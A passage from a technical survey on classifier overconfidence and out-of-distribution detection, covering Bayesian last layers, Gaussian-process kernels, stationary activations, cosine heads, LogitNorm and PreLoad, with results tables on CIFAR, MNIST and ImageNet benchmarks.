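The library's default also chooses the prior variance differently, by maximising the marginal likelihood. This is the probability that the model gives to the training labels when averaged over the prior, so computing it requires neither held-out data nor noise. Like the held-out likelihood, however, it does not directly reward low confidence far from the training data.

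On ordinary OOD images, a Bayesian last layer can lower confidence substantially while barely improving detection. Daxberger and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10, averaging over several OOD sets. Their most robust last-layer version lowered mean maximum confidence (MMC) from the point estimate's 0.761 to 0.557, but raised AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.924. A deep ensemble lowered MMC less, to 0.654, but reached an AUROC of 0.940. Ensembles and most of the other Bayesian methods in the comparison took two to five times as long as the point estimate to train and run, whereas the last-layer approximation added almost no time.

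### Learning the Gaussian during training

The Laplace approximation adds uncertainty to a network whose features developed without it. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train the features and the Gaussian together. Their method, VBLL, gives each class k a Gaussian over its row of output weights, so its logit has a mean m_k and a variance v_k for every input. For a classifier with T training examples, training maximises

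average over training examples of [ m_y − log(exp(m₁ + v₁/2) + … + exp(m_K + v_K/2)) ] − D/T

where y is the correct class and D measures how far the Gaussians have moved from their prior. With all variances at zero, the part in square brackets is the ordinary log-probability of the correct class. Variance at a training example enlarges the sum and lowers the objective, so training reduces it there. The term D resists shrinking the variance in directions where the data give no reason to. The whole expression is a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, divided by T, and training needs no sampling.

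The extra computation per input grows with K times the square of the number of features, or with K times the number of features if each class's Gaussian has a diagonal covariance. Two-class VBLL still puts a Gaussian over the weights on top of ReLU features, so the 2020 theorem applies to it too.

Harrison and colleagues compared methods on a Wide ResNet, a larger network than the ResNet-18 used in the 2020 experiments. The first four columns show AUROC, and the last shows calibration error on CIFAR-100, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

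| Method | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.795 | 0.107 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.965 | 0.898 | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.210 |
| VBLL, trained with the features | 0.969 | 0.900 | 0.849 | 0.791 | 0.040 |
| VBLL, fitted afterwards | 0.943 | 0.895 | 0.843 | 0.804 | 0.063 |
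| Deep ensemble | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 | 0.814 | 0.041 |

Last-layer Laplace and VBLL trained with the features both improve the detection of house numbers and beat the ensemble on that test. VBLL fitted afterwards does so only for the CIFAR-100 network. On near-OOD images, the gains are at most 0.016, and VBLL trained with the features is slightly worse than the point estimate on CIFAR-100. The Laplace approximation doubles the calibration error on CIFAR-100 but reduces it on CIFAR-10 from 0.028 to 0.010.

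A second version of VBLL models the feature vectors of each class as a Gaussian and uses the density under these Gaussians as its OOD score. It did worse than the point estimate, with AUROCs for the CIFAR-10 network of 0.925 on SVHN and 0.804 on CIFAR-100. Re-estimating the Gaussians after training raised these to 0.950 and 0.893.

### When the variance is too small or too large

Simplifying the covariance can cause part of the error. Mean-field variational inference uses an independent Gaussian for every weight. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) proves that, in Bayesian linear regression, this approximation makes the variance too small on average but too large along the main direction of the training data.

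Treating the weights as independent in the posterior can remove the difference in variance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model might have two weights with prior variance 1 and 100 training examples that all have the feature vector (1, 1) and noise variance 1. The exact posterior variance of the output is 0.010 at the familiar input (1, 1) and 2 at (1, −1), where the training data give no information about the output. Treating the weights as independent gives a variance of 0.020 at both inputs, which is twice the exact value at the familiar input and about 100 times too small at the unfamiliar one.

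A diagonal Laplace approximation gives the same answer in this example. This may help explain why Daxberger and colleagues found that diagonal approximations did significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones. The theorem concerns regression, so it is only suggestive for classifiers.

A last-layer method can also make errors because it treats the features as certain. If an unfamiliar image produces the same feature vector as a training image, it gets the same logits, variance and confidence. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* lists this and the assumption that the posterior has a single peak as basic limitations of the approach. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) adds that a VBLL classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features and forecasts uncertainty poorly where data are sparse.

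Researchers disagree about how much is lost by ignoring the earlier layers. In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue that this omission makes standard last-layer methods underestimate uncertainty. Their correction projects the derivatives of the network's output with respect to all its weights onto the space of last-layer features. They prove that the resulting variance is never smaller than the standard one, and they report better calibration and uncertainty estimates on regression, image classification and out-of-distribution detection.

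Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite practical conclusion in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* They compared uncertainty in the last layer with uncertainty in all the layers, using a linear approximation of the network in both cases. They tested how well the variance of the predicted probabilities separated correct predictions from errors and from OOD images, on image classifiers ranging from a small ResNet on FashionMNIST to a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Neither version was consistently better, but the last-layer version needed much less time and memory. Deep ensembles did best overall, but they needed too much computation to run on ImageNet.

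In their theory, which covers randomly initialised networks, a Bayesian last layer has one disadvantage, which arises when training examples vastly outnumber the layer's units. ImageNet is such a case, with 1.28 million images for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. The disadvantage disappeared in small trained networks.

The two findings are compatible because a larger variance does not necessarily rank inputs better. Doubling every input's variance would leave the AUROC of a variance score unchanged but would change the confidence a user sees. The correction by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues may therefore matter more for calibrated probabilities than for a detector that only has to rank inputs.

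## Can a Gaussian process bring confidence down to chance?

A Bayesian last layer can leave confidence well above chance far from the data, because a logit's mean and standard deviation grow at the same rate. Confidence falls to 1/K only if the standard deviation grows faster than the mean, or if the means of all the logits return to the same value. A Gaussian process can do either, depending on its kernel.

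### A distribution over functions

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which a function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, which is usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) determine a GP. The kernel is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, so the variance at x is k(x, x).

Suppose one observes the function's values y at T training inputs. At a new input x, the updated distribution is Gaussian with

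mean = kᵀG⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀG⁻¹k

G is the T × T matrix of kernel values between training inputs (plus any noise variance on its diagonal), and the vector k holds the kernel values between x and the training inputs. The subtracted term is how much the data reduce the uncertainty at x. Class labels are not direct observations of the function, so classification needs a further approximation. Inverting G takes computation proportional to T³, and for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, G has 2.5 billion entries.

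A Bayesian last layer with fixed features is a GP with kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x′), where Σ is the covariance of the weights. The classifier's behaviour far from the training data therefore depends on how k(x, x) grows.

### Why finitely many ReLU features fall short

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig argue in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that Bayesian ReLU networks stay overconfident because they have finitely many features. For example, a network whose input is a single number x might have features max(0, x − c) for c = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If each feature has an independent random weight with variance 1, the variance of the output is the sum of (x − c)² over the features with c < x.

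| x | Ten features (c = 0 to 9) | A feature at every whole number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 385 | 385 |
| 100 | 91,285 | 338,350 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 million | 334 million |

As x increases from 100 to 1,000, the variance grows about 109-fold with ten features and 987-fold with unlimited features. All ten features are active beyond x = 9, so the ten-feature model's variance then grows only with the square of x. With unlimited features, the number of active features also grows in proportion to x, so the variance grows with the cube of x.

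### Building the cubic kernel

The kernel takes three steps to build.

1. Place J features at even intervals between 0 and some largest value L, and give each weight the variance σ²L/J, so that the total stays finite as J grows. In the limit of infinitely many features, the sum becomes an integral. For positive x and x′, the kernel is σ² times the integral of (x − c)(x′ − c) over c from 0 to the smaller of x and x′. At x = x′ this equals σ²x³/3. L drops out once it exceeds the inputs, so the features can extend for ever. This is the cubic spline kernel, known long before its use here.
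2. Add a mirrored set of features, max(0, −x − c), because the first set is zero for every negative x. The variance is now σ²|x|³/3 on both sides and exactly zero at the origin.
3. For an input with d numbers, average the one-dimensional kernels over the d coordinates. A product would not work, because a single coordinate at zero would cancel the uncertainty from all the others.

Multiplying an input by a multiplies the variance of this double-sided kernel by exactly a³.

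### Adding it to a trained network

The method, ReLU-GP residual, adds an independent random function with this kernel to each logit of a Bayesian network that has already finished training. Strictly, one should then update the combined model on the training data, which would require the large matrix inversion. Kristiadi and colleagues avoid it by centring and scaling the inputs so that the data lie near the origin, where the kernel is almost zero. The added function then has almost no covariance with anything in the training set, so the data can tell the model almost nothing about it. The combined distribution of a logit is approximately Gaussian with

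mean = the trained network's logit

variance = the Bayesian network's variance + k(x, x)

The approximation leaves the mean unchanged because the exact update to the mean is proportional to the network's errors on the training labels, which are small for a well-trained network. It also omits a negative term from the variance, but that term grows no faster than a² and cannot affect the limit.

The kernel is small near the data, though larger than the paper claims. If an input's squared length is at most δ, with δ below 1, its coordinates can be as large as √δ, so the kernel is at most of order δ^1.5. The paper's lemma gives δ³ because its proof limits each coordinate to δ.

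### Uniform confidence in the limit

The main theorem shows that, for any number of classes K and any input x other than zero, the probability of each class at ax tends to 1/K as a grows. The proof uses a linear approximation of the network around its trained weights and a version of the probit formula that divides each class's mean logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is that logit's variance. The mean grows in proportion to a and the divisor in proportion to a^1.5, so every resulting logit shrinks to zero.

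The table continues the two-class example from the Bayesian last layer, where the mean was 2a and the variance was 4a². The last column adds a cubic term.

| Scale a | Confidence, variance 4a² | Confidence, variance 4a² + a³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.762 |
| 20 | 0.831 | 0.657 |
| 100 | 0.831 | 0.578 |
| 10,000 | 0.831 | 0.508 |

Confidence approaches one half slowly. Its excess over one half shrinks in proportion to 1/√a, so reducing it tenfold requires a hundredfold increase in the scale a. CCU's Gaussian densities instead shift the weight to the uniform prediction exponentially fast in the squared distance.

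The limit does not depend on either approximation in the proof. For a given draw of the weights and of one random function per class, the network's logits grow in proportion to a, while the random functions grow in proportion to a^1.5 and eventually determine which class has the highest total. The random functions are independent and equally variable across classes, so each class has the highest total in 1/K of the draws, and an exact average over draws is uniform.

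An average over a few draws stays above chance. If ten draws each put all their probability on a random one of ten classes, the most popular class gets 27.5% of the probability on average. Kristiadi and colleagues averaged ten draws when they tested the method on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. The table shows the mean maximum confidence (MMC) with and without the kernel. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through near its end.

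| Bayesian method | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-10, with | SVHN, without | SVHN, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, all layers | 0.645 | 0.299 | 0.634 | 0.275 |
| SWAG | 0.635 | 0.293 | 0.502 | 0.275 |
| Deep kernel learning | 0.464 | 0.220 | 0.491 | 0.221 |

The two values of 0.275 are what ten random votes would give, so the remaining gap to 0.1 comes from the number of draws, not the kernel. Deep kernel learning went lower, presumably because some of its draws spread their probability over several classes. A second test used scaled test images. The confidence of a last-layer Laplace approximation stayed far above 0.1 on MNIST, but adding the kernel brought confidence down to chance on MNIST and the other three datasets at fairly small scaling factors.

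### Using hidden features near the data

An unfamiliar photograph has ordinary pixel values, so a kernel on the pixels adds very little variance to it. Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the kernel to each hidden layer (in a ResNet, to the output of each residual block), where unusual images may produce unusual values. They standardize each unit using its training mean and standard deviation, then add up the kernel values from all the layers. The sum still includes the pixel term, so the predicted class probabilities still approach uniform as inputs move infinitely far from the training data.

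The added variance depends only on how far each value is from its average, not on where individual training examples lie. An input in a gap between two classes therefore gets almost no added variance if it is close to the overall average.

Each layer has its own σ², and two ways of choosing these values gave different results. One maximises the probability of the correct labels on 2,000 held-out images. The other adds a term that rewards uniform predictions on blurred and shuffled training images, the kind of noise Hein and colleagues used. The table shows FPR95 for a last-layer Laplace approximation with and without the kernel. "Clothing" means the FashionMNIST images.

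| Training set | OOD images | Point estimate | Ensemble | Laplace | Kernel, tuned on familiar images | Kernel, tuned on noise too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.245 | 0.214 | 0.233 | 0.219 | 0.217 |
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.268 | 0.113 | 0.191 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.293 | 0.370 | 0.248 | 0.251 | 0.233 |
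| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.615 | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.547 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clothing | 0.453 | 0.441 | 0.347 | 0.345 | 0.164 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.789 | 0.655 | 0.774 | 0.782 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.779 | 0.783 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 0.558 | 0.949 | 0.470 | 0.240 | 0.296 |

The kernel helps a great deal on MNIST, where the Laplace approximation alone accepted nearly all the uniform noise. It helps the other networks just as clearly on noise and images of clothing, but changes little on photographs. For the CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100 images, tuning on noise lowers FPR95 from 0.582 to 0.547 but also lowers AUROC from 0.880 to 0.870, so the gain depends on the threshold. The CIFAR-100 network gets slightly worse at rejecting both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

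Tuning on noise also makes the classifier underconfident on familiar images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stays at 94.3%, but average confidence on the test images falls from 0.934 to 0.859, and the calibration error rises from 0.028 to 0.125. When σ² is tuned only on familiar images, the calibration error is 0.036. Kristiadi and colleagues explain that each layer has a single multiplier, which cannot give outliers a high variance and nearby training images a low one. The tuned values fit this explanation, since adding noise to the tuning raised σ² for the CIFAR-10 pixels from 0.0036 to 47. The variance near the data was then no longer negligible, although the derivation assumes it is.

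Replacing the noise with small ImageNet photographs raised the calibration error on CIFAR-10 further, to 0.203. OOD detection improved on SVHN and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 it got worse, despite the paper's claim that it improved, with the FPR95 averaged over all the OOD sets rising from 0.242 to 0.395.

The method needs no retraining. Besides the one number per layer, it stores the averages and standard deviations of the hidden values. Each prediction requires one extra pass through the trained network, one kernel evaluation per layer and, for each draw, one random number per class. The extra pass is unnecessary when only the last layer is Bayesian, because computing the features already provides the hidden values. Kristiadi and colleagues consider the added computation negligible compared with running the network for many sampled weights. Fitting a GP with the same kernel to the errors of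 a point estimate requires inference over the training set and can change the predictions. In their comparison, it left confidence on scaled noise at 0.220, no lower than the added kernel achieved with deep kernel learning.

### A Gaussian process as the output layer

A GP can also replace the output layer. In 2016, Andrew Gordon Wilson and others introduced deep kernel learning, which places a GP on top of features computed by a neural network and trains the two together. Practical versions summarise the data with a much smaller set of points to avoid inverting a matrix with a row for every training example.

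The kernel determines how such a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference x − x′. One example, the squared exponential kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), falls to zero as the inputs move apart. Far from all the training features, every entry of the vector k in the formulas above is therefore close to zero. The mean returns to its prior value of zero, the variance returns to its prior value, and all the classes become equally likely. With the added ReLU kernel, the classes also become equally likely in the limit, even though the mean keeps growing, because the standard deviation grows faster.

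With a stationary kernel, confidence falls to chance only if an unfamiliar input's features lie far from those of the training data. A network can map an unfamiliar image to features near those of the training data, so SNGP, another GP method, constrains the hidden layers to prevent this.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* tests deep kernel learning with the same networks as its other experiments, averaging over 20 draws.

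| Training set | OOD images | MMC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.565 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.506 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 0.586 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 0.431 | 0.903 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.727 | 0.631 |

The model's confidence on scaled noise stays far above chance, but it still detects the noise well because its confidence on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images is higher, at 0.975. On MNIST it succeeds where the last-layer Laplace approximation failed. It also beats Laplace on house numbers for CIFAR-10 (0.986 against 0.964), but on CIFAR-100 it does much worse than the unmodified network, which scored 0.788. Kristiadi and colleagues prefer the Laplace approximation because it generally did better in their tests and needs no retraining.

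### Activations that make the prior stationary

The remaining approach is to change the activation function, the function that each hidden unit applies. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a GP as the layer grows infinitely wide. The activation and the distribution of the weights determine the GP's kernel, and the ReLU kernel is not stationary. One can therefore choose a kernel that behaves well far from the training data and look for an activation that produces it.

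Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, did this for the Matérn family, a widely used group of stationary kernels with a parameter ν that sets how smooth the functions are. Up to a constant, the activation for a positive input t is

t^(ν − 1/2) · exp(−λt)

and it is zero for negative t, with λ = √(2ν)/ℓ for a length scale ℓ. For ν = 3/2 or more, the unit rises from zero, peaks and decays again, and as ν grows the curve approaches a bell shape.

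Such a unit responds only to a limited range of inputs, so the resulting kernel is only locally stationary. It equals the Matérn kernel multiplied by a factor that shrinks as either input moves away from the origin. Far from the origin, every unit outputs almost zero, so the mean and variance of the logits approach zero. Confidence still falls to chance if the output biases are equal, but a detector that flags inputs with high variance would miss these inputs.

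Meronen and colleagues trained a classifier on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. They added one layer before the output of a pretrained image network and changed only that layer's activation. The ReLU and Matérn versions both reached 97% accuracy. They measured uncertainty by how much the outputs varied across dropout masks. This spread did not separate known from unknown classes with ReLU, but it did with Matérn activations, and the separation improved as the functions got rougher (lower ν). In a second test, on simulated radar signals from 100 known emitters, the Matérn version separated unknown emitters better at almost the same accuracy (59.3% and 59.5% for the two networks). Most of the evidence is histograms, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other methods.

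### Periodic activations

Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, removed the shrinking factor by using activations that repeat for ever. Take the activation √2·sin(t) and a bias b drawn uniformly from −π to π. For a one-dimensional input and a weight w, the product of a unit's outputs at x and x′ is

2 sin(wx + b) sin(wx′ + b) = cos(w(x − x′)) − cos(w(x + x′) + 2b)

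Averaging over b removes the second term. The remaining term depends only on x − x′, so the kernel is stationary everywhere, and the variance at any x is cos(0) = 1. Averaging the cosine over the weights then gives the kernel, whose form depends on the weight distribution. Gaussian weights give the squared exponential kernel, and Student-t weights, which have heavier tails, give a Matérn kernel.

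A triangle wave and a periodic version of ReLU produce approximately the same kernels. The periodic ReLU is piecewise linear, but the scaling theorem does not apply to it because it has infinitely many pieces, so an input keeps entering new linear regions as it is scaled up.

The result concerns the prior of an infinitely wide layer. A finite layer of sine units nearly repeats its outputs at some distant inputs, which can then look like training data. These repetitions are rarer in wider layers. However, Meronen and colleagues found that a network with only 30 hidden units behaved much like its infinite counterpart on a two-dimensional toy problem. They sampled the network's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but slow.

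In larger tests, the networks again differed only in the last hidden layer. On MNIST digits rotated at test time, the ReLU and stationary networks lost accuracy at similar rates, but only the ReLU network remained overconfident. On CIFAR-10, with SWAG for the weights, the entropy of the predictions separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones to some extent for every activation. The variance of the predictions differed more clearly between activations. The ReLU network's variance was higher on CIFAR-100 than on the house numbers of SVHN, although CIFAR-100 is more similar to CIFAR-10. The locally stationary network had low variance on all the test sets.

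Periodic networks were harder to train than the alternatives. The derivation depends on the uncertainty about the biases, which the Laplace approximation and SWAG often estimated poorly. Meronen and colleagues needed relatively many hidden units to compensate.

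## What happens if the logits are bounded or outgrown by an extra class?

Bayesian and Gaussian-process methods control confidence by adding uncertainty to the logits. Another approach keeps a single trained network and changes how it turns features into logits, either by limiting the size of the logits or by adding an "unknown" class whose logit grows faster than the others. Both changes need only one forward pass per input.

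### Cosine heads

An ordinary logit, w_k · φ + b_k, grows with the length of the feature vector φ. A cosine head ignores lengths and uses only the angle θ_k between φ and the weight vector w_k of class k:

z_k = s · cos θ_k, where cos θ_k = (w_k · φ) / (‖w_k‖ ‖φ‖)

Here s is a positive scale. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the winning logit is at most s, every other logit is at least −s, and no class can lead another by more than 2s. Putting that gap into the formula for confidence gives

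confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−2s))

For ten classes, the bound on confidence is 0.451 at s = 1, 0.858 at s = 2, 0.9996 at s = 5 and above 0.9999999 at s = 10. Bounding the logits therefore limits confidence usefully only when s is small. But cross-entropy training favors a larger s, because at s = 1 even a perfect classifier has a loss of at least −log 0.451, or 0.797.

With a fixed scale s, confidence levels off as an input x is multiplied by a growing factor a. In the final linear region the feature vector is aUx + c, and its direction approaches that of Ux as a grows, so every cosine approaches a constant. Training does not determine these constants, so the limiting confidence can still be high. At s = 16, if the top class's cosine exceeds every other by 0.44, the ten-class confidence is at least 0.992.

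*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) was an early paper to use such a head for OOD detection. Its network predicts s for each input as the exponential of a batch-normalised linear function of φ. At test time, batch normalisation uses fixed averages from training, so the exponent is eventually linear in a along a ray, and s usually grows exponentially or shrinks to zero. If s grows, confidence typically approaches 1 even faster than in an ordinary ReLU network. If s shrinks to zero, confidence falls to 1/K. The bound above gives no protection because s has no upper limit.

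Their detector avoids this problem by using the largest cosine as its score instead of the confidence. On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 0.944 to 0.995 on SVHN house numbers and from 0.897 to 0.940 on photographs of food. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.975 and from 0.893 to 0.925, respectively. Accuracy fell from 95.99% to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.04% to 78.53% on CIFAR-100. Techapanurak and colleagues suggest keeping a second, ordinary network for classification if this loss matters.

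They also varied the output layer and measured AUROC on resized Tiny ImageNet photographs:

| Output layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.892 | 0.766 |
| Ordinary logits times a predicted scale | 0.957 | 0.887 |
| Cosine, s = 16 | 0.941 | 0.828 |
| Cosine, s = 32 | 0.965 | 0.890 |
| Cosine, s = 64 | 0.871 | 0.957 |
| Cosine, s = 128 | 0.620 | 0.948 |
| Cosine, predicted scale | 0.977 | 0.958 |

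The best fixed scale differs between the two tasks, and choosing it by detection performance would require OOD data. Predicting the scale avoids that choice and provides much of the gain even without cosines. The absolute detection scores are probably inflated, since Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) excluded the resized Tiny ImageNet images from the *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark because obvious artifacts make them trivial to detect.

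The cosine also carries information in networks trained without it. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that removing the biases and normalising the feature and class vectors of a trained network preserved most of its detection performance, with little loss of accuracy. Techapanurak and colleagues left open why the cosine works so well. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) counts the lack of an explanation among the method's weaknesses, along with the lower accuracy and the need to switch off weight decay (the penalty on large weights) in the last layer.

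### LogitNorm bounds the logits only during training

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, trace overconfidence to the length of the logit vector. Once a network classifies a training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy without changing the answer. Training therefore keeps lengthening the logits, and Wei and colleagues observed this on both CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar house numbers. Their method, LogitNorm, removes the incentive by dividing the logit vector z by its length ‖z‖ inside the loss:

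loss = −log [ exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / (exp(z₁ / (τ‖z‖)) + … + exp(z_K / (τ‖z‖))) ]

Here y is the correct class. The divided vector always has length 1/τ, so only its direction affects the loss. Wei and colleagues use τ = 0.04 on CIFAR-10, which fixes the length at 25. They need a small τ because the loss cannot fall below log(1 + (K − 1) · exp(−2/τ)). This is the same limit as for a cosine head, with 1/τ in place of s.

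At test time, however, their detector computes the softmax from the undivided logits, so the classifier is an ordinary ReLU network and the scaling theorem applies unchanged.

The method helps on ordinary images because the network gives unfamiliar ones shorter logit vectors. The table shows average logit vector lengths for CIFAR-10 networks with SVHN as the OOD set, and the FPR95 averaged over six OOD sets. The logit penalty adds the length of the logit vector to the ordinary loss.

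| Loss | Length, CIFAR-10 | Length, SVHN | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.495 |
| Logit penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.576 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.157 |

The penalty shortens the logits on both groups but makes detection worse, so short logits alone do not help. With LogitNorm, the logits on CIFAR-10 test images are three times as long as those on house numbers. With ten classes, one logit in a vector of length L can exceed all the others by at most 1.054L. At the average lengths in the table, confidence therefore cannot exceed 0.35 on a CIFAR-10 image or 0.16 on a house number.

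This makes the raw probabilities far too low for a classifier that is right about 95% of the time. The calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.670, compared with 0.032 for cross-entropy. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.004 and 0.007, respectively.

LogitNorm relies on familiar images having longer logit vectors than unfamiliar ones, but scaling any input eventually makes its logit vector longer than that of any test image. Dividing by τ‖z‖ at test time as well would stop this growth, and confidence would level off as it does with a fixed-scale cosine head. But at τ = 0.04, confidence reaches 0.992 when the top logit leads the others by only 0.28 times the vector's length, and the division would discard the difference in length between familiar and unfamiliar images. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) also cautions that normalising logits after training is a different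 technique from LogitNorm and behaves differently.

### How the gains held up

In the original tests, LogitNorm reduced FPR95 on house numbers from 0.503 to 0.080 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and from 0.791 to 0.460 for models trained on CIFAR-100. On photographs of scenes, FPR95 barely changed for CIFAR-100 (0.811 to 0.802). Accuracy stayed almost the same. However, none of the six OOD sets was as close to the training data as CIFAR-100 is to CIFAR-10.

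Zhang and colleagues retested the method under a common protocol with separate near and far OOD sets. They also tested G-ODIN, which Wei and colleagues group with the cosine heads because it combines a cosine with a learned scale. The table gives AUROC, with confidence as the score for the ordinary, LogitNorm and ELogitNorm networks. ImageNet-1K is the full 1,000-class task, and ELogitNorm is a later variant tested under the same protocol.

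| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| G-ODIN | 0.891 | 0.955 | 0.857 | 0.773 | 0.923 | 0.708 | 0.855 |
| LogitNorm | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.930 | 0.746 | 0.915 |
| ELogitNorm | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.845 | 0.831 | 0.936 | 0.769 | 0.932 |

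All three methods improve far OOD detection on every task, although G-ODIN gains almost nothing on ImageNet-1K. Near OOD detection improves clearly only on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm is worse than the ordinary network at near OOD detection on both ImageNet tasks and on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC is 0.785 compared with 0.803. It also loses some accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.06% to 94.30%) and CIFAR-100 (77.25% to 76.34%), a loss that Wei and colleagues had not found.

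Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that LogitNorm compresses the features into a few directions and encourages them to collapse towards the origin. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, they propose ELogitNorm, a loss that divides the logits by the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class and each other class. It has no τ to tune. On SSB-hard, the harder of the two near sets for ImageNet-1K, LogitNorm lowered AUROC from the ordinary network's 0.721 to 0.675, while ELogitNorm reached 0.705.

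Calibration depends heavily on keeping the division at test time. On CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues' network had a calibration error of 0.018 with the division and 0.267 without it. The division makes confidence level off as inputs are scaled up, because the gaps between logits grow at the same rate as the distances to the boundaries. If the division is removed, the scaling theorem applies again.

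### An extra class with a squared logit

A classifier can also have an extra output for "none of the known classes", trained on auxiliary outliers. If this output is an ordinary logit, it exceeds the others far along a ray only if its slope happens to be the largest. Otherwise, the network's confidence in a known class approaches 1.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, change the form of the extra logit so that it must win. Their method, PreLoad, computes it from the squares of the d features:

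z_unknown = u₁φ₁² + … + u_dφ_d² + b, with every uᵢ above 0

The network learns the logarithm of each uᵢ, which keeps these weights positive. When an input is scaled by a, the ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to a, while the extra logit grows in proportion to a² if any feature keeps growing.

The extra class can take over only very far from the training data. Suppose there is a single feature φ = a, the leading known class has a logit of 2a, and the extra class has a logit of 0.01a². At a = 100 the known class leads by 200 to 100, so the network is practically certain of it. The extra class overtakes it only beyond a = 200. The theorems concern the limit and give no distance by which the extra class must overtake.

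Rashid and colleagues prove that, for any feature extractor, ReLU or not, the probability of a known class cannot tend to 1 as the input is scaled. If the known class's logit grows without limit, the features must grow too, and the extra logit then grows faster. If the known class's logit stays bounded, its lead over the extra logit is also bounded, because the extra logit never falls below the constant b. The result still allows the probability to tend to 0.9999.

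For ReLU networks, the stronger theorem guarantees that the extra class eventually has the highest probability for almost every input, and its proof shows that this probability tends to 1. The theorem assumes that no two entries of Ux, which lists the slope of each feature along the ray, are equal in any linear region.

That assumption is too strict for ordinary ReLU layers. Inactive units all have a slope of zero, so any region with two inactive units violates it. The proof requires only that the length of the feature vector grow without limit, so the conclusion still holds if Ux has at least one nonzero entry in the final region. It can fail if every feature stops changing, for example because the whole last hidden layer is off, since a known class may then keep the highest probability.

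Far from the data, PreLoad shrinks the probabilities of all the known classes towards zero, but the ratios between them still depend on the ordinary logits, so these classes do not become equally likely. Dropping the extra class and recomputing the softmax over the known ones brings back the original overconfidence.

Confidence can tend to 1 only if the largest logit's lead over the others grows without limit. Rashid and colleagues observe that layer normalization, which rescales hidden values separately for each input, also keeps this lead bounded. As with a cosine head, the bounded lead may still be large enough for near certainty.

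### PreLoad on inputs scaled by 10,000

Rashid and colleagues trained small LeNet networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a Wide ResNet on each of the other datasets. They used 300,000 images released by Hendrycks and colleagues as outliers. They tested two kinds of far-away input: uniform noise multiplied by 10,000, and uniform noise moved a distance of 10,000 in a random direction. Each cell gives FPR95 for the two kinds, in that order, averaged over five training runs.

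| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
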